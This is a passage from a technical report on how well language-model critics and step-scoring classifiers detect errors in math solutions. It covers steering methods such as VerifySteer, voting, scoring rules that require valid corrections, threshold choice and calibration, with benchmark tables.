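Someone filtering training data cares about the first column. A missed error puts bad reasoning into the training set, while a false alarm only wastes a sound solution, and a misplaced error does no harm if the whole solution goes in the bin. A person looking for the fault cares about the second column, because a wrong location means time spent on a step that may be fine. In grading, a miss gives undeserved credit and a false alarm takes away deserved credit, so both matter about equally. A wrong location leaves a pass-or-fail grade unchanged but spoils partial credit and feedback. (About four fifths of these solutions are flawed. With more sound solutions in the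 mix, the first column would look better and the second worse.)

### Adjusting a critic's strictness

One solution in *ProcessBench* simplifies x − 16 + 100 − 25 to x + 69 − 25 and then to x + 44, but the correct result is x + 59. Qwen3-8B repeated the faulty line in its critique and found no error. In another case, it rejected a correct calculation of the area of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle because the diagram did not make clear which side was the length, although the area is 20 square yards either way.

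To test whether the model leans towards a verdict before it writes about a step, Zhou and colleagues had it check 500 flawed solutions 16 times each, and kept the solutions on which it had missed the error in at least one attempt and located it exactly in another. They then recorded the model's internal state at the blank line just before it discussed the faulty step. The difference between the two averages gives a direction:

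d = (average state before a correct rejection) − (average state before a false acceptance)

While the model checks a new solution, the program shifts the state h at each blank line:

h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

Here α sets the strength of the push, and the rescaling keeps the size of the state unchanged. On the MATH problems in *ProcessBench*, this reduced missed errors by up to 33.3%. A second direction, built in the same way from sound solutions, reduced false alarms by up to 56.5%. Both figures come from the best of many settings the researchers tried on those same problems, so the effects would probably be smaller in a fresh test.

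Pushing the model in the same direction on every solution reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. The researchers' full method, VerifySteer, therefore uses a small extra network to predict from the model's internal state whether the solution is sound. Based on that prediction, it pushes the model towards strictness, towards leniency or not at all, and it makes no change at blank lines where the state already points the right way. The balanced F1 scores below come from its two-way version. The strict prompts are instructions to check more carefully or more critically.

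| Critic and benchmark | Standard prompt | Strict prompt | Voting | VerifySteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, *ProcessBench* | 20.9 | 25.1 | 26.0 (four) | 29.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, *ProcessBench* | 65.9 | 69.9 | 72.2 (four) | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with extended reasoning, *Hard2Verify* | 22.4 | 29.1 | 31.2 (eight) | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, *Hard2Verify* | 41.5 (own prompt) | – | 42.7 (eight) | 51.1 |

For Qwen3-8B on *ProcessBench*, the gain over the strict prompt is only 2.4 points, and the researchers used results from the benchmark's GSM8K set to choose where to intervene. They also set different intervention strengths for the easier and harder sets. VerifySteer's clearest advantage there is that it matches a vote of four with about a quarter of the computation. The result is more impressive for FARE-20B, a trained reasoning verifier, which located about 59 of the 158 errors instead of 45 and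 passed 34 of the 42 sound solutions instead of 32.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (March 2026), Phan, Nguyen and colleagues reported a related direction. They planted errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in a model's own reasoning and let it continue. On grade-school problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 carried the error through to a wrong conclusion but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. The researchers calculated the direction as the difference between the average internal states behind these recovered answers and those from ordinary runs on the same problems.

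Adding the resulting "critique" direction raised error accuracy on *ProcessBench* by about 5 points in all four models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. Subtracting it lowered error accuracy. In one arithmetic example, the unmodified 32B model rechecked the sum 7 + 2 + 20 and confirmed the wrong answer, 30. With the direction added, it gave the correct sum, 29.

It is less clear that the direction improves a model's judgement. In Qwen3-4B, the same push slightly lowered correct accuracy, as would happen if the model had just become more suspicious. Overall F1 still rose, but a lenient critic's F1 can rise simply because the critic becomes stricter, since its error accuracy is lower than its correct accuracy.

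Neither method works through an ordinary commercial service, where users can only change the prompt, which gives them only imprecise control. Telling Qwen3-1.7B to be as critical as possible raised its error accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9 to 22.2 but cut its correct accuracy from 96.4 to 76.7. The larger Qwen3-8B gained 4 points in error accuracy and lost only 2 in correct accuracy. The same wording did not help on *Hard2Verify*, so Zhou and colleagues had to use another prompt there.

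### Verdicts that change and verdicts that never come

A critic's false alarms seem to vary more between runs than its misses do. Voting over eight Qwen3-8B verdicts on *Hard2Verify* raised correct accuracy from 78.6 to 92.1, but error accuracy only rose from 18.0 to 18.8. FARE-20B showed the same pattern, with correct accuracy rising from 76.2 to 87.3 and error accuracy staying at about 28. Voting therefore reduces false alarms but does little to reduce missed errors, at least on hard proofs.

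Results also differ between studies. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 16 of the 158 errors on *Hard2Verify* in both the original test and the strictness study. But it accepted 18 of the 42 error-free solutions in the original test and 29 in the later one, probably because the prompts or settings differed. Its balanced F1 rose only from 16.4 to 17.7, so a reader comparing F1 scores alone would miss this change.

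Some replies contain no usable verdict. A likely example is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small programming model whose results appear in the appendix to *ProcessBench*. With one greedy answer per solution, it passed 20.2% of the correct GSM8K solutions and located none of the errors. With a vote over eight answers, it passed all the correct solutions and located 7.7% of the errors. If the model had found fault with four fifths of the correct solutions, a vote would be unlikely to pass them all, so most of the greedy replies probably had no step number that Zheng and colleagues could extract.

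Missing verdicts are easier to handle than wrong ones, because a program can detect them and query the critic again. The program should not count a missing verdict as "no error", since that would turn a formatting problem into a missed error. Retrying may not be enough when the critic is stuck in a loop. A short round of training usually worked better for the reasoning models that Khalifa and colleagues tested.

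### The right step for the wrong reason

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic checking a solution to a handshake-counting problem. The critic named step 2 as the first error, as the human annotators had, so an ordinary benchmark would score it as fully correct. But it had misdiagnosed the mistake, and its corrected solution gave 22 handshakes instead of 12.

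Tang and colleagues therefore changed the scoring in this January 2025 work. A critic must also supply a correction that leads to a valid solution, but the location it gives for the error may be off by one step, because many errors could reasonably belong to either of two neighbouring steps. The table compares this rule with the standard scores from *ProcessBench*, where each model also gave a single answer.

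| Balanced F1 | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, exact step | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |
| o1-mini, nearby step and valid correction | 88.0 | 81.1 | 53.0 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, exact step | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, nearby step and valid correction | 68.9 | 50.9 | 25.5 | 20.0 |

On Omni-MATH, o1-mini's score falls by more than half, even though the rule on location is looser. A critic can see exactly why a step fails and still be unable to finish an olympiad problem, and the prompts also differed, so the drop doesn't show that o1-mini misunderstood half of the errors it found. In *AdvancedMathBench*, which requires the location and the right reason but no new solution, scores fell by an average of 12 points.

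Tang and colleagues also used corrections to improve the critic. They showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a correct reference solution before it criticised another solution, because without a reference it often approved flawed work. They kept a critique only if the model judged the corrected solution error-free. About half of the 665,000 critiques passed. After training on 170,000 of those that passed, the model no longer needed a reference, and its average under the stricter rule rose from 37.8 to 45.0. That average includes a test set from PRM800K. In a smaller experiment, leaving out the check on corrections lowered the score by 3 points.

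A critic's written explanation gives the reader something to test. Readers can see that the objection to the 4-by-5 rectangle is baseless, and a critic that offers a counterexample has more or less proved its point. With only a low score from a classifier, the reader has to find the fault alone. An explanation is much weaker evidence when it approves a step, because the critic may have copied the faulty calculation, as Qwen3-8B did with x + 44. A critic's claim that it checked the step again adds little unless it shows the new calculation.

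### Repeatable scores and a movable threshold

A step classifier doesn't sample words at random, so it gives the same text the same scores every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) reran Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on *ProcessBench* and got an average F1 of 73.0, compared with the published 73.5. No prompted critic in this report's comparisons has been as easy to reproduce.

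Repeatability also has a drawback: a classifier that misjudges a step will misjudge it on every run, so rerunning it won't reveal the mistake. When a critic's eight verdicts disagree, they at least show that the judgment is uncertain. Agreement is a less reliable sign that the judgment is right, since even four different commercial models mislabelled the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench.

The classifier's user also has to choose a threshold, and one that works well on easy problems can work poorly on hard ones. The table shows the results when Zheng and colleagues replaced the Skywork classifiers' GSM8K threshold with the best one for each set.

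| Classifier and problem set | Error accuracy, GSM8K threshold → best | Correct accuracy, GSM8K threshold → best | Balanced F1, GSM8K threshold → best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B, MATH | 37.9 → 38.2 | 65.3 → 70.4 | 48.0 → 49.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 15.4 → 15.3 | 26.0 → 47.5 | 19.3 → 23.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B, Omni-MATH | 13.6 → 14.0 | 32.8 → 58.5 | 19.2 → 22.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, MATH | 43.8 → 44.1 | 69.2 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 54.4 |
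| Skywork-PRM-7B, OlympiadBench | 17.9 → 18.9 | 31.9 → 48.1 | 22.9 → 27.1 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B, Omni-MATH | 14.0 → 14.4 | 41.9 → 58.1 | 21.0 → 23.1 |

On OlympiadBench, the 7B classifier wrongly flags 231 of the 339 sound solutions with the GSM8K threshold, compared with 176 with the best threshold. The F1 scores understate this large change in false alarms because error accuracy is low and hardly moves.

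Longer solutions explain only part of this. On GSM8K, the 7B classifier passes 82.9% of sound solutions, which average 5.1 steps. If every step has the same independent chance of a false alarm, that chance is about 3.6%. At the same rate, the classifier would pass about 73% of sound OlympiadBench solutions, which average 8.7 steps. It actually passes 31.9%, so it must give sound steps lower scores when the problem is hard.

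Better training seems to reduce the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B has a natural threshold of 0.5, and when Agnihotri and Kapoor refitted its scores and threshold on 100 labelled solutions, its average F1 was 72.2, no better than before.

### Do step scores match real error rates?

A classifier is well calibrated if, among the steps it scores at about 0.8, about 80% are correct. The usual measure sorts the scores into bins and averages the mismatch:

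calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |average score in bin b − share correct in bin b|

where n_b is the number of steps in bin b and N is the total. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared scores with human labels on 16,548 *ProcessBench* steps. After adjustment on 100 labelled solutions, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a calibration error of 0.012, which is very low. They do not give the figure before adjustment.

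A classifier can have a low calibration error and still be useless. Judging by the number of steps, the labels probably run up to the first error in each solution, which would make about 13% of the steps wrong. A program that gave every step a score of 0.87 would then have almost no calibration error but would never find a mistake. The Brier score, the average squared difference between score and label, penalizes such a program. It would score 0.116, while the Qwen classifier scores 0.051 (lower is better).

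Calibration may also fail to carry over to harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their own model, which estimates whether a final answer is right, on problems of mixed difficulty. On hard problems, it gave an average probability of 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. Hard problems thus made this model too lenient and the Skywork classifiers too strict, so without some labelled examples it is difficult to know which way to move a threshold.

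In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found much higher calibration error for the same Qwen classifier. The error was 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH problems and 0.24 to 0.51 on problems from AIME, a harder competition, depending on which model wrote the solutions. Nearly all of it came from scores that were too high. But they compared the scores with the chance of reaching the right answer, which can be low even after a sound step, so a high score is not always a mistake about the step itself.

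A classifier's scores should be recalibrated before they are used as estimates of the chance of success. Park and colleagues retrained the classifier's last layer on the results of continued solutions, which brought the error on AIME below 0.10 for every model. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that another recalibration method also helps, except where the scores already fit well.

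Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the right verdict depends on the task. Suppose a solution has nine steps, and each has a 0.9 chance of being correct if the steps before it are. The chance that the whole solution is correct is 0.9⁹, or 39%. A classifier that flags only steps scoring below 0.5 would pass this solution, even though it probably contains an error. Someone filtering training data should multiply the scores and reject it. For locating the first error, "no error" is still the best single answer, because no step has more than a 10% chance of being the first mistake.

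### Failures and remedies

| Method | Failure | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted critic | Misses the same errors repeatedly | A vote of eight moved Qwen3-8B's error accuracy on *Hard2Verify* only from 18.0 to 18.8 | A stricter prompt, or steering if the model is open |
| Prompted critic | Raises false alarms that vary between runs | The same vote raised correct accuracy from 78.6 to 92.1 | Voting |
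| Prompted critic | Gives no usable verdict | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passed 20.2% of sound GSM8K solutions with one answer and 100% with a vote | Detect the gap and ask again, or train the critic |
| Prompted critic | Names the right step for the wrong reason | The handshake correction gave 22 instead of 12 | Require a valid correction and read the explanation |
| Step classifier | Raises more false alarms when the threshold comes from easier problems | Skywork-PRM-7B passed 31.9% of sound OlympiadBench solutions instead of 48.1% | Refit the threshold on labelled solutions of similar difficulty |
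| Step classifier | Overstates the chance of a right final answer | Calibration error of 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME | Recalibrate on continued solutions |
| Step classifier | Repeats its mistakes and gives no reasons | Only 23 of the 72B classifier's 72 alarms on *Hard2Verify* named the right step | Have a critic or a person check the alarms |
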